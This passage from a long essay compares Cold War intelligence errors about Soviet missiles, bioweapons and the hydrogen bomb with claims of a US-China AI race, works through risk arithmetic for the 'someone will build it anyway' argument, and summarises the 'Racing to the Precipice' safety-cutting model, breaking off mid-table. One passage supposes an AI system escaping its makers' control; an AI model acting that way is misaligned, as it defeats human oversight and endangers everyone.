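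After the Soviet launches of 1957, the United States reacted to the early forecasts by starting or accelerating about a dozen strategic attack programmes at once, according to Bird and Bird in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA study of the episode. They write that the 1961 estimate gave officials their first solid basis in seven years for deciding what to buy. Even so, the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, which suggests that the gap had helped to start the build-up but was no longer sustaining it.

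Ellsberg also concluded from the count that Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had not taken the Soviet Union's only opportunity, between 1959 and 1962, to build enough missiles to disarm the United States in a surprise attack. Ellsberg and his colleagues had assumed that they faced a second Hitler bent on conquest, and he wrote that the new figures "virtually demolished" that premise. Their view of the rival's character had rested partly on their belief about its missiles, so it needed a new defence once those missiles turned out not to exist.

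### Moscow's gap

Soviet officials made the same kind of mistake about American germ weapons. President Nixon renounced them in 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks and closed its programme. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972, but within two years it had created Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes and factories. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people and hid much of the largest biological weapons programme in history.

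Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy director, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues took it for granted that the Americans were cheating too. In December 1991 he toured the former American sites with a Soviet delegation, found no sign of it and resigned soon after he got home. Alibek later emigrated to the United States, where his story was welcome, so his account of why he changed his mind calls for some caution. It does fit the inspections, which found no American programme.

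The mistaken belief in an American biological arsenal was also convenient. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, attributes much of the Soviet expansion to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a molecular biologist high in the Academy of Sciences. He persuaded Soviet leaders that their country's biology had fallen behind the West's, which was true, and that a military programme would help it catch up. The scientific lag and the imagined American arsenal both helped justify the same budget. Soviet leaders who intended to break the treaty also found it easy to believe that the United States would.

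### The bomb that came early

American analysts made the opposite error about the first Soviet atomic bomb. In October 1946 the Office of Reports and Estimates, soon to be part of the new CIA, expected one between 1950 and 1953. Further study made the forecast less accurate. In the summer of 1948 the official judgement, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, was that a Soviet bomb was "remotely possible" by mid-1950 at the earliest, and that the most probable date was mid-1953. The office repeated those dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its bomb.

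Steury traces the mistake mainly to assumptions about uranium. The United States had nearly all the high-grade ore, an Anglo-American trust had bought up supplies elsewhere, and an export ban covered the equipment needed to process it. Pre-war geological surveys showed little ore on Soviet territory. The analysts concluded that the Soviets could fuel nothing larger than a small experimental reactor, and assumed that progress from there would follow the American timetable. They left out what the Soviets had gained from spies and captured German scientists, and from knowing for certain that a bomb would work.

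The analysts also had good evidence against their own view. In early 1947 an informant at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in East Germany, reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tonnes a month of very pure calcium, which is useful for extracting uranium metal. Total American output was three to five tonnes a year. The analysts calculated that the Bitterfeld calcium could yield some 60 tonnes of uranium metal a month, but they rejected this answer because, according to the surveys, the ore did not exist. In fact the Soviets were already mining poor but usable deposits in the Urals.

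Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* recounts that the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, afterwards denied that the agency had been surprised, arguing that its estimate was off by only a "few months". That is fair only if one uses the earliest date the agency thought possible, since the date it thought most probable was off by nearly four years.

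### Bias or large errors

People who warn against racing to build advanced AI often cite the German bomb and the missile gap together. Szilard and Ellsberg both dreaded nuclear weapons but helped speed up work on them because they wrongly thought a totalitarian state was ahead. People who make this comparison advise making sure a race exists before joining it, and spending money to find out.

A critic could object that two or three chosen cases don't prove a pattern. These cases are famous because the estimates were wrong, and accurate estimates get less attention. For example, the forecasts for Soviet medium-range missiles aimed at Europe held up well when they were checked against satellite evidence in 1961. Nitze also later learned that the Soviets had started work on a hydrogen bomb before Truman did, so the builders' fear was sound in that case.

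Garthoff's chapter allows a rough count. Besides the two famous gaps, he lists overestimates of Soviet submarines, aircraft carriers, all-weather fighters, early atomic stockpiles and, in the late 1950s, troops. He lists underestimates of military spending, medium bombers, uranium production and, in the early 1950s, troops. The first atomic bomb and the missiles of the 1960s also count as underestimates. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*, analysts underestimated missile launchers in the 1960s by about as many as they had overestimated them in the decade before. That makes seven overestimates and six underestimates. The items differ too much in importance for the totals to mean much, but they don't support the idea that American intelligence always exaggerated.

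Some of the estimators did have a bias. The Air Force gave the highest missile figures year after year, too consistently to be bad luck, while the Army and Navy gave lower ones that were closer to the truth.

Overestimates and underestimates both pushed policy toward new weapons. Garthoff thinks that none of the lesser mistakes on his list influenced national policy much, whereas the two gaps led to new weapons. But the underestimate of 1949 did too, because the shock of the Soviet test prompted the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb. That underestimate also discredited analysts who had been calm about the Soviet threat. The Office of Reports and Estimates had insisted through the late 1940s that Soviet moves, however menacing, were unlikely to lead to an attack on the West, and Steury cites research showing that it was right. When the government abolished the office in late 1950, the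 leading complaint against it was that it had misjudged the Soviet bomb.

That year officials also disregarded the parts of estimates they did not like. NSC-68 adopted a CIA forecast that the Soviets would have 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954, which was somewhat too high, and made 1954 the year of greatest danger. It ignored the agency's accompanying judgement that even 200 bombs would not necessarily lead Moscow to attack. The military intelligence offices and the State Department's own analysts had dissented from that judgement, and two months later the CIA abandoned it under pressure. In August 1950 an internal CIA memorandum credited the Soviets with 25 bombs ready for use against the United States, when they had none.

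### Why the errors lasted

Secrecy made all of these mistakes possible. Soviet police controlled foreigners' movements and punished citizens who talked to them, so American agencies had few sources until they could photograph the country from above. The supposed bomber and missile gaps each disappeared within about two years of good photography.

Secrecy alone would lead analysts to overestimate a rival as well as underestimate it, but they also leaned towards the worst plausible case. Garthoff says they did so because an underestimate could bring disaster, while an overestimate would only mean some extra insurance. From 1946 to 1952, the agencies regularly put the Soviet capacity for all-out attack one and a half to two years away in their worst-case papers, and postponed the date each time it passed.

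The insurance argument leaves out half of the break-even rule. When a larger weapons programme can itself cause a catastrophe, the premium includes some share of r × C as well as money. Planners who assume the worst case about the rival but the ordinary case about their own accidents will nearly always conclude that they should go ahead.

When the evidence was thin, each service could interpret it to suit its interests. Soviet missile tests almost stopped for a time in 1958 and 1959. The Air Force thought the design was finished and the missiles were on their way to their bases. The CIA, Army and Navy thought the missile had problems, and they were right. The Air Force ran the American missile programme and stood to gain from a large Soviet one. The Army and Navy competed with it for money, so their more accurate forecasts may also have come partly from self-interest.

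Soviet leaders also encouraged overestimates of their strength. Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and Cabell's memorandum notes that Soviet propaganda carefully built up an image of great ICBM strength while the leaders deployed only a few. The bluff made sense for a weaker power that wanted to frighten a stronger one, but it gave the stronger one a reason to build more. Anyone who uses a rival's boasts as evidence has to consider what the rival gains by boasting.

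### Is China racing?

The dispute over Chinese AI mixes two separate questions. The first is whether China's government is trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or outperform people at most mental work, before the United States does. The second is how far Chinese companies' models trail American ones.

Most of the published evidence on the Chinese government's aims suggests that it is not racing. According to Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive statement of national AI strategy, is about spreading AI through industry and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. China's five-year plan, released in March 2026, promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told Transformer that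 the Communist Party asks what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals in five years' time, and that the AI+ plan continues the approach of six years ago. The state also has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, as a crash programme would require.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubt that AGI is close, and that the real race is between American companies, which use the threat of Chinese AGI to fend off regulation. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reach the same conclusion in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). They add that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has let Nvidia sell some powerful chips to China.

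These sources are less independent than they look. The Transformer article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and Transformer's editor, and Rendall and colleagues rely on Ó hÉigeartaigh for their central quotation. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, provides better support. In April he told a congressional committee investigating Chinese theft of American AI that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at AGI, although he favours export controls. No public document can rule out a secret project, and the Soviet Union for years denied having Biopreparat, its biological weapons programme. But a secret AGI project would need enormous numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, so it would be harder to hide than a germ laboratory.

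There is strong evidence that Chinese companies are close competitors. Chan estimated that the best Chinese models were several months or more behind the American ones, which agrees with Anthropic's estimate. DeepSeek and Alibaba both talk of reaching AGI. China is also working hard to make its own chips, and domestic suppliers had 41% of the Chinese market for AI chips in 2025, where Nvidia had held 90% or more before 2023. But Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend about $650 billion in 2026 alone.

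China may keep up with the United States despite the spending gap and the chip shortage. Chinese laboratories have made up for scarce chips with more efficient designs, smuggled hardware, computers rented abroad and training on the outputs of American models, and Chan says that copying does not fully explain their progress. If the United States relaxes because of the chip gap, it risks repeating a mistake American analysts made about Soviet uranium in 1948. They identified one scarce input, assumed that the Soviet Union needed as much of it as they did, and discounted signs that it was managing without, such as the Bitterfeld calcium.

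Analysts today have an advantage over those of 1960 because many leading Chinese companies publish their models for anyone to download and test, whereas outsiders could not test Soviet missiles. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is still harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Unreleased models and government intentions are also harder to judge than released models. Even so, the lag in public models is probably known to within a few months, while estimates of Soviet missiles in mid-1961 differed by a factor of more than ten. On the evidence so far, China is a close commercial and technical competitor whose government wants widespread AI and has not committed to building superintelligence first.

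Americans were warning of a close Chinese rival in AI before there was one. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer summarises, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officers of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that his company would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. An unnamed official later decided that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch", though that does not settle what Altman believed. China did publish a plan that year to lead the world in AI by 2030, which an anxious reader could have taken for something more. But no such project has come to light in the nine years since, and Altman was asking for money as he made the claim. The US Air Force was in a similar position in 1960 with its estimates of Soviet missiles, but satellite photographs eventually corrected those, and no comparable evidence was available to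 check Altman's claim.

### Creating the race

A false estimate can become true if the rival reacts to it. Garthoff calls the failure to see this a blind spot in American intelligence. Analysts almost never considered that Moscow was partly responding to American weapons, including weapons built in response to exaggerated estimates of Soviet forces. The missile record fits his point. The United States raced ahead of a Soviet force that barely existed, and during the 1960s Soviet leaders made sacrifices that CIA analysts had not expected in order to match or exceed the American missile force. By 1971 they had the 1,450 launchers that the Air Force had predicted for 1966. They would surely have built many missiles without the American buildup, but no one can say how many fewer, or how much later.

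Several writers expect the same with AI. Rendall and colleagues write that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to if the story of a race takes hold. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025), the technology analyst Paul Triolo described the race to AGI as a "self-fulfilling prophecy". He notes that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, supports staying ahead of China but warned in 2017 that such a race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". Amodei could answer that China was far behind in 2017 and is not now.

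The best evidence that American behaviour changes Chinese behaviour concerns chips. China had wanted its own chip industry for decades and set ambitious targets for it in 2014. Chan says that two rounds of American restrictions, on Huawei under Trump and on advanced chips under Biden, sent "shockwaves" through the Chinese system and made self-sufficiency an urgent priority. He compares the resulting effort to the Manhattan Project. But export controls are actions, and they would have alarmed Beijing whatever Americans had said about them.

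There is less evidence about the effects of talk alone. Samm Sacks, a researcher at New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released its AI Action Plan in July 2025. A Chinese participant complained that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules. That is one person's remark, and China's five-year plan, adopted eight months later, still treats AGI cautiously. American race talk has therefore not yet produced the Chinese programme it describes.

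If the programme prompted the rival to speed up, builders would have to recalculate Δq, the amount by which the programme lowers the rival's chance of prevailing. They usually calculate it by assuming that the rival's effort stays the same whether they speed up or stop. When a rival speeds up in response, the reduction is smaller than they estimated. A programme that led an idle rival to start competing could even raise the rival's chance of prevailing. Δq would then be negative, and the break-even rule would not justify taking any risk.

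## The argument that the rival will build it anyway

A rival's determination can also make a dangerous programme look less risky. Builders who are sure that someone else will build the technology can argue that the danger will exist with or without them, so they should be held responsible only for the small part their own work adds. This replacement argument lowers r in the break-even rule, and builders can use it even if they don't care who wins. Officials who wanted the hydrogen bomb used a version of it in 1949, and heads of AI companies use it today.

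### The arithmetic

Suppose a programme has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a rival has an 80% chance of building the same technology at the same risk. If the builder abstains, the chance of catastrophe is still 4% (80% of 5%). If the builder goes ahead and the rival gives up, it is 5%. Going ahead therefore adds one percentage point, and the builder can fairly claim that stopping would have reduced the risk only slightly.

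Now suppose the rival does not give up. Either programme can go wrong, and the chance that neither does is 0.95 × 0.96, or 91.2%. The risk is then 8.8%, so the builder has added 4.8 points, almost the whole of the original 5%. The rival was equally determined at the outset in both cases, but the discount almost disappears if the builder doesn't stop it.

| What happens | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the builder |
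|---|---|---|
| The builder abstains | 4% | None |
| The builder goes ahead and the rival gives up | 5% | 1 point |
| The builder waits, and builds only if the rival does | 7.8% | 3.8 points |
| The builder goes ahead and the rival is as likely to build as before | 8.8% | 4.8 points |
| The builder goes ahead and the alarmed rival is now certain to build | 9.75% | 5.75 points |

In the bottom row the builder adds more than the programme's own 5%, because the rival would not have been certain to build otherwise.

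These figures assume that the rival is equally careful. If the rival is careless and its risk is 10%, the total risk is 8% when the builder abstains. Building first lowers the total to 5% if the rival then stops, but raises it to 12.6% if the rival carries on as before.

The figures also assume that the two programmes fail independently, which is wrong for dangers that any builder would set off. If the air had been as easy to ignite as Teller feared in 1942, the first bomb would have ignited it, and a second programme would have added no danger. The builder in the example would then add one point whether or not the rival stopped. So the replacement argument is sound for hazards like this but much weaker for accidents and wars, which each new arsenal can cause separately.

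### The advisers' reply

Truman announced the first Soviet atomic test on 23 September 1949, and a small group began to press for the hydrogen bomb, or "super", in response. According to York's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), the group included Teller, the Berkeley physicists Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez, Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, and Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the bomb programme. In York's summary, they argued that the Soviets were bound to build the weapon eventually, so forgoing it would at best make the United States a second-class power and at worst amount to surrender. They also held that building it was morally no different from building any other weapon.

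The commission consulted its General Advisory Committee (1949), a panel of scientists under Oppenheimer, which met on 29 and 30 October. None of the eight members present would endorse a high-priority programme to build the hydrogen bomb, although they thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing one within five years. They warned that its explosive power would have no upper limit, because adding more deuterium, which was cheap, would always make a bigger explosion. The same report called for more fissionable material and for atomic bombs that armies could use on the battlefield, so the members were not opposed to nuclear weapons in general.

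Six of the eight, including Oppenheimer and Conant, signed an annex saying that a super bomb "should never be produced". They answered the replacement argument by saying that American work on the weapon would not deter the Soviets from developing it, and that if the Soviets used one, the existing stock of atomic bombs could do comparable damage in return. If American work would not stop the Soviets, the United States could not excuse the danger of its own bomb by saying that the danger would exist anyway. If atomic bombs were enough for retaliation, it would also lose little by coming second. The six were too hopeful about timing, though. They thought it by no means certain that the Soviets would have a super bomb within ten years, but the Soviets had one in six years.

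Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote a separate annex, in which they called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the president to say so publicly and to invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. The pledge would not have depended on trust or inspectors, because all eight had agreed that nobody could be sure a design worked without exploding it, and Fermi and Rabi thought it highly probable that the United States would detect a foreign test. It had just detected the first Soviet one, with a monitoring system that, according to Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, existed because Strauss had pushed for it.

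### Strauss's case

The five commissioners split three to two against the bomb. But all five agreed, according to the memorandum Lilienthal sent Truman as the commission's chairman (Lilienthal, 1949, in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949, National Security Affairs*), that the Soviets knew the principles, could probably build the weapon about as fast as the Americans, and could not test one unnoticed. They also accepted that a super programme might add little to the damage the United States could inflict by 1956. Henry Smyth, one of the three opponents, argued that a decision not to build was easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed.

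Gordon Dean, who favoured the bomb, replied that a public renunciation would give the Soviet Union "a potential monopoly". But he and Strauss recommended trying secret talks with Moscow about controlling weapons of mass destruction before going ahead. Strauss (1949) set out his own reasons in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* of 25 November. He left out the talks and recommended building the bomb at the highest priority, subject to advice from the Departments of Defense and State.

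In his memorandum, he made the replacement argument in civilisational terms. He wrote that a "government of atheists" was unlikely to give up the weapon on moral grounds, and he quoted George Washington to argue that nations cannot be moral without religion. He thought that the bomb might take only about two years to perfect and that a Soviet project might already be well on the way to completion. He also objected on practical grounds that the Kremlin would not believe a renunciation, and that if the United States reversed it during a crisis, Moscow could see that as hostile.

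Strauss also appealed to the "historic policy" of never being less well armed than any other country, and gave the naval ratios of the 1920s as an example. But those ratios came from a treaty in which the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit their battleships, so the precedent supports Dean's plan for talks better than it supports Strauss's recommendation.

His argument about the weapon's own danger was stronger. The commission's memorandum had mentioned the possibility that as few as ten super bombs would dangerously pollute the atmosphere. Strauss reported that later studies had raised the number to many hundreds. This was evidence about r itself and did not depend on what the Soviets might do.

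### Whether the Russians could do it

Truman gave the question to a special committee of the National Security Council: Acheson, Lilienthal and the Secretary of Defense, Louis Johnson. Johnson wanted the bomb and Lilienthal opposed it, so Acheson's view settled the matter. Acheson told an aide he did not see how anyone could persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm by example. By the usual account, the three men's meeting with Truman on 31 January 1950 lasted seven minutes. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, they told him yes, and he said the United States therefore had no choice.

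They answered him correctly, but he had not asked about most of what he needed to know. A rival's ability to build a weapon does not show that one's own programme will stop it, or that being second would be disastrous. The advisory committee had raised both points three months earlier.

Truman's order was more cautious than the story suggests. Truman (1950), in a letter kept in his *President's Secretary's Files*, directed the commission to find out whether a thermonuclear weapon was feasible and to decide the scale and pace of the work with the Department of Defense. In public he said only that work would continue. According to The New York Review of Books, he secretly ordered an all-out effort in early March. By then Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had confessed to spying for the Soviet Union. Holloway notes that the confession came too late to affect the January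 decision, but Teller and others used it to argue that the Soviets might have a head start.

### What the Soviets were doing

Soviet work on the hydrogen bomb was well under way before Truman made his decision. In June 1948, according to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*, the Soviet authorities had assigned a group under the physicist Igor Tamm, including his student Andrei Sakharov, to study whether such a bomb was feasible. Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* reports that they enlarged the project because Fuchs's reports were so detailed that Soviet leaders took them as proof of an intensive American effort. The Soviet leaders were therefore making the replacement argument too, but York writes that the American work had never had a very high priority and had produced no practical result.

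Truman's announcement then sped up Soviet work. Goncharov, in *The Race Accelerates*, reports that the committee in charge of the Soviet bomb took up the matter within four days. On 26 February the Council of Ministers ordered work on two designs, with a test of a small model in June 1952 and a full-scale weapon in 1954. Goncharov worked at the Soviet weapons laboratory and drew on a presidential archive closed to foreign scholars, so outsiders cannot easily check his account. But his account is unflattering to the laboratory, describing missed deadlines and years spent on a design that could not work.

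| Date | Country | Test | Energy released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | "Mike", the first full-scale hydrogen bomb, which weighed over 50 tons and could not serve as a weapon | 10 megatons |
| November 1952 | United States | "King", the largest bomb to use fission alone | 0.5 megatons |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | "Layer cake", a fission bomb with layers of fusion fuel, small enough for an aircraft | 0.4 megatons |
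| 1 March 1954 | United States | "Bravo", a hydrogen bomb that could be adapted for aircraft | 15 megatons |
| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union | First full-scale Soviet hydrogen bomb, dropped from an aircraft | 1.6 megatons |

*Sakharov's H-bomb* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 1990) compares like designs and finds that the Soviets were three years behind the Americans, from November 1952 to November 1955. People who defend Truman's decision often point out that the Soviets followed Mike within ten months, but they are counting the layer cake, a different kind of bomb. In Mike and Bravo, a fission bomb compressed and lit a separate charge of fusion fuel, which could be as large as the designers liked. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had worked out how to do this in early 1951. The layer cake could not be scaled up in the same way, and it was weaker than King, which the Americans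 had already tested.

### Could the United States have waited?

Sakharov thought American restraint would have achieved nothing. In his memoirs, which NEI Magazine quotes, he wrote that Stalin and Lavrenti Beria, the police chief who ran the bomb project, already understood the weapon's potential and that nothing could have dissuaded them from developing it. He thought they would have seen an American renunciation as a "cunning, deceitful manoeuvre" or as stupidity or weakness, and would have exploited it in either case. Strauss had predicted much the same in 1949.

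Sakharov is a strong witness because he knew the Soviet programme from the inside and, by the time he wrote, was a dissident who had campaigned against the arms race and disagreed with Teller about missile defence. In the American Institute of Physics' *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution* he calls his own position in the 1940s and 1950s almost a mirror image of Teller's. But he was a physicist at a closed laboratory, not an adviser to Stalin, so he was inferring what Stalin would have thought. His judgement also covers a short period, since Stalin died in March 1953 and Beria fell from power that summer.

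York had built hydrogen bombs too, as the first director of Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory. He came to believe that the United States could safely have waited, even if Stalin had shown no restraint, and he argued this in his 1975 article and his 1976 book, *The Advisors*. In both of his alternative histories, the Soviets ignore the American example and test the layer cake in August 1953, as they really did. The Americans detect the test, start a crash programme with better computers and more data than they had in 1950, and test a full-scale hydrogen bomb between September 1955 and April 1956.

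In York's worst plausible case, the Soviets test their hydrogen bomb in November 1955, as they did in reality, and both countries get the weapon at about the same time. In the case he thought most probable, Soviet scientists never see an American hydrogen bomb explode, do not know a better design exists, and take until 1957 or 1958. In both cases, the United States has the King fission bomb and a large stock of ordinary atomic bombs in the meantime. *What If Truman Hadn't Ordered the H-bomb Crash Program?* (Wellerstein, 2012) puts the 1955 stockpiles at 3,057 American bombs and 200 Soviet ones.

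York and Sakharov therefore disagree less than people often suppose. Both expected the Soviet government to go ahead. Sakharov argued that Stalin would have tried to exploit a renunciation, and York argued that being the only one with a new kind of bomb for a few months would have given Stalin very little advantage against 3,000 of the old kind.

The Russian archives support part of York's argument. He assumed that Mike had shown the Soviets the way, and perhaps given them clues in its fallout. Holloway, reading Goncharov, concludes that Soviet designers learned nothing of interest from Mike, although Beria did use it to urge them on. Bravo mattered much more. Goncharov writes that news of the explosion showed that an effective design existed, and that the Soviet team found the principle in March and April 1954. But Sakharov and his colleague Yakov Zel'dovich had already proposed in January,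 six weeks before Bravo, using one bomb to compress another. Without American tests the Soviets would probably have needed longer, but perhaps not the two or three extra years that York allowed.

York's conclusion also depends on the layer cake, which in his histories alerts the Americans more than two years before the real Soviet hydrogen bomb. Had the Soviets gone straight to the better design and first tested it in November 1955, an American programme that started then and took 33 months, as the real one did, would have finished in August 1958, leaving the Soviets with a monopoly for almost three years. Wellerstein questions whether Teller and Ulam would have had their idea without the crash programme, but he still thinks American atomic bombs would have deterred the Soviets.

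York wrote with knowledge of the test dates that Truman lacked. According to Holloway, the United States had no information about the Soviet thermonuclear programme before August 1953, so an official in 1950 could reasonably worry that Strauss was right and a Soviet bomb was nearly ready. But Truman already had the most important facts in York's case. The commission had told him in November 1949 that it could probably detect a Soviet test and that super bombs might not greatly increase American striking power by 1956. The advocates were right that the Soviets would build the bomb, but this did not show that the United States had to start at once.

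The benefit of waiting is harder to judge. York thought a delay might have lasted until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power, and that they might have agreed not to build the weapon, since both were more interested in arms limits than their predecessors. He put the chance of this at much less than even but thought it worth a small risk. Arms Control Wonk's blog post *The Advisors* (2011) quotes a broader claim from his book of the same name, that the United States, because it was richer and its science more dynamic, had repeatedly driven the arms race faster than its own security required. If he was right, the rival that was supposedly going to build a weapon anyway often did so only because the Americans had.

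The advisers paid for their opposition. Their chairman's stand against the super became one of the charges at his 1954 security hearing.

### The argument applied to AI

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has applied the replacement argument to AI in two essays. *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) is mostly about the good AI could do. In its section on geopolitics, Amodei proposes an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure its supply of advanced chips, develop AI quickly, keep the chips from adversaries, and offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support.

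In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) calls the coming of powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable". He argues that nobody can stop it, because if one company gave up, others would get there almost as quickly, and if every company in the democracies gave up, authoritarian countries would carry on. He still wants governments to adopt limited rules now, and sees a decent chance that much stronger action will become necessary if evidence of imminent danger appears.

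The claim about other companies is true. Several American firms are close behind one another, and none could stop the rest by dropping out. But this does not excuse the firm that makes the argument. If five programmes each have an independent 5% chance of an accident, the combined risk is about 23%, and it falls only to about 19% when one company leaves. Each company therefore adds about four points, even if the other four are certain to carry on. A firm can claim to add less than that only if its presence makes the others more careful, or if its customers would otherwise go to a more reckless competitor.

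The claim about China is partly true. Chinese companies would probably reach today's American level without further American progress, though Beijing has not committed itself to building superintelligence. Unlike Truman's programme, Amodei's entente includes a way of holding the rival back, through chip controls. But the United States could impose those controls without building anything more dangerous. If controls cut the rival's chance of building from 80% to 40%, the risk would be 2% with American restraint and 6.9% with an American programme. The controls make the world safer in both cases, but the programme still adds 4.9 percentage points of risk.

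Amodei has a good answer, which is that export controls would not hold China back forever, and that democracies without powerful AI would eventually be at the mercy of a dictatorship that had it. This argument concerns Δq and D, the chance of defeat and the harm it would do. It may be right, but it does not make the programme itself any less dangerous. A builder can say that the programme will keep a rival from prevailing, or that the rival will run the same risks regardless, but a builder who believes both still has to count nearly the whole of r.

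American progress may also make the rival more likely to succeed. Training on the outputs of American models gives Chinese laboratories more direct help than Soviet physicists got from Bravo, and everyone else learns what is possible from each new American model. If a programme speeds up its rival, the bottom row of the table fits it better than the row in which the rival gives up.

Critics of racing reply that AI differs from the hydrogen bomb because an AI system that escaped its makers' control would endanger them along with everyone else. Stalin had no such selfish reason to hold back, since his bomb threatened his enemies and not him. In *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is therefore not in the interest of any country, even the one in the lead. They think racing would substantially raise the risk of catastrophe,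 partly by making nuclear war more likely and partly by leaving safety researchers too little time. They also doubt that the winner could dominate the losers, and they think cooperation, perhaps backed by deterrence, would secure most of the benefits that racing promises.

People who expect any advanced AI to escape control, whoever builds it, are like someone who believed Teller's fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. If they are right, a rival that understands the danger will also want to stop, so its chance of building is not fixed at 80%. But the rival has to believe in the danger. American executives who call AI a threat to humanity while spending hundreds of billions of dollars on it give Chinese officials some reason to doubt that they mean it, much as Stalin would have doubted a similar warning from Truman. People who expect AI to escape control ask for a treaty rather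 than American restraint alone because they think an American halt would save the world only if China halted too.

Fermi and Rabi could propose a treaty without inspectors because a hydrogen bomb test shakes the ground and scatters radioactive dust across the world. Training an AI model produces no comparable signal. Outsiders can see large data centres but cannot easily tell what the computers are doing, and a company may use a powerful model internally for months before anyone else hears of it. York's recommended policy of waiting and watching for the rival's first test is therefore harder to follow in AI. The United States had years to respond to the layer cake, so waiting would also be riskier in AI if a lead of a few months could decide the contest, as Brose and Aschenbrenner believe.

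Smyth's point about reversing a decision still holds. A company that pauses can start again if it keeps its staff and computers, but it cannot recall a dangerous model it has published for anyone to download. By late 2026 Amodei himself was proposing that companies pace their work at the frontier, which he would have no reason to do if he thought the outcome entirely inevitable.

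## Risk-taking in race models and experiments

A close race can make a programme more dangerous, because each side can go faster by testing less and expects the other to do the same. The replacement argument overlooks this by assuming that the danger is fixed and that the only question is who runs the programme. Theorists have worked out how strong competitive pressure should be for teams that calculate correctly, and psychologists have looked for it among football coaches, students and programmers.

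### Racing to the precipice

The best-known model, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), comes from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (no risk). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.

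The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI avoids disaster. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

| Outcome | Payoff to a team |
|---|---|
| It wins and its AI works | 1 |
| A rival wins and the rival's AI works | 1 − e |
| The winner's AI causes a disaster, whoever won | 0 |

Enmity, e, is D ÷ C in the break-even rule. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, which would mean preferring a disaster to a rival's win. Compton wrote that Nazi rule would be better than a chance of ending mankind, which puts his enmity below 1.

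The size of µ determines how much a team gains by skimping on safety. If µ is large, the most capable team usually wins, however careful each team is. If µ is close to 0, the teams are nearly equal, so a small cut in safety decides the race and they take no precautions. Every team in the model has to race and chooses only how carefully.

### The same race with more hatred

If two teams know nothing about either side's capability, µ is 1, and both start at full safety, each has an even chance of winning. If one team then cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 51%. This gains the team 0.01 × e, where e is the difference in value between winning and the rival winning. But the team wins about half the time, and each win now carries a 1% chance of disaster, so the cut also adds an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.005.

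With enmity at 0.5, the gain is also 0.005, so neither team has a reason to cut safety. Both stay at full safety, and the chance of disaster is zero.

With enmity at 1, a cut in safety gains a team 0.01, twice what it loses, so both teams cut. They keep cutting until safety has fallen to 0.5. At that point the winner's AI has a 50% chance of causing a disaster, so winning is worth half as much, and another cut would lose a team as much as it gained.

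The technology and the teams' abilities are the same in both cases. The only difference is how bad each team thinks the other's victory would be, which is the belief that a civilisational narrative acts on. Cutting precautions leaves the hostile teams worse off even by their own standards. Each still wins half the time, but expects a payoff of 0.25 instead of the 0.5 it would expect if both kept full precautions.

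In this example, enmity affects the chance of disaster only above a threshold. A narrative that raised enmity from 0.1 to 0.4 would not change that chance, while one that raised it from 0.5 to 0.75 would create a one-in-three chance of disaster. The threshold is lower when more teams compete. With five teams, the chance of disaster is 60% at an enmity of 0.5 and 80% at an enmity of 1.

### When teams know where they stand

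Armstrong and colleagues also solve the race for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams with µ at 1:

| What each team knows | Enmity 0.1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
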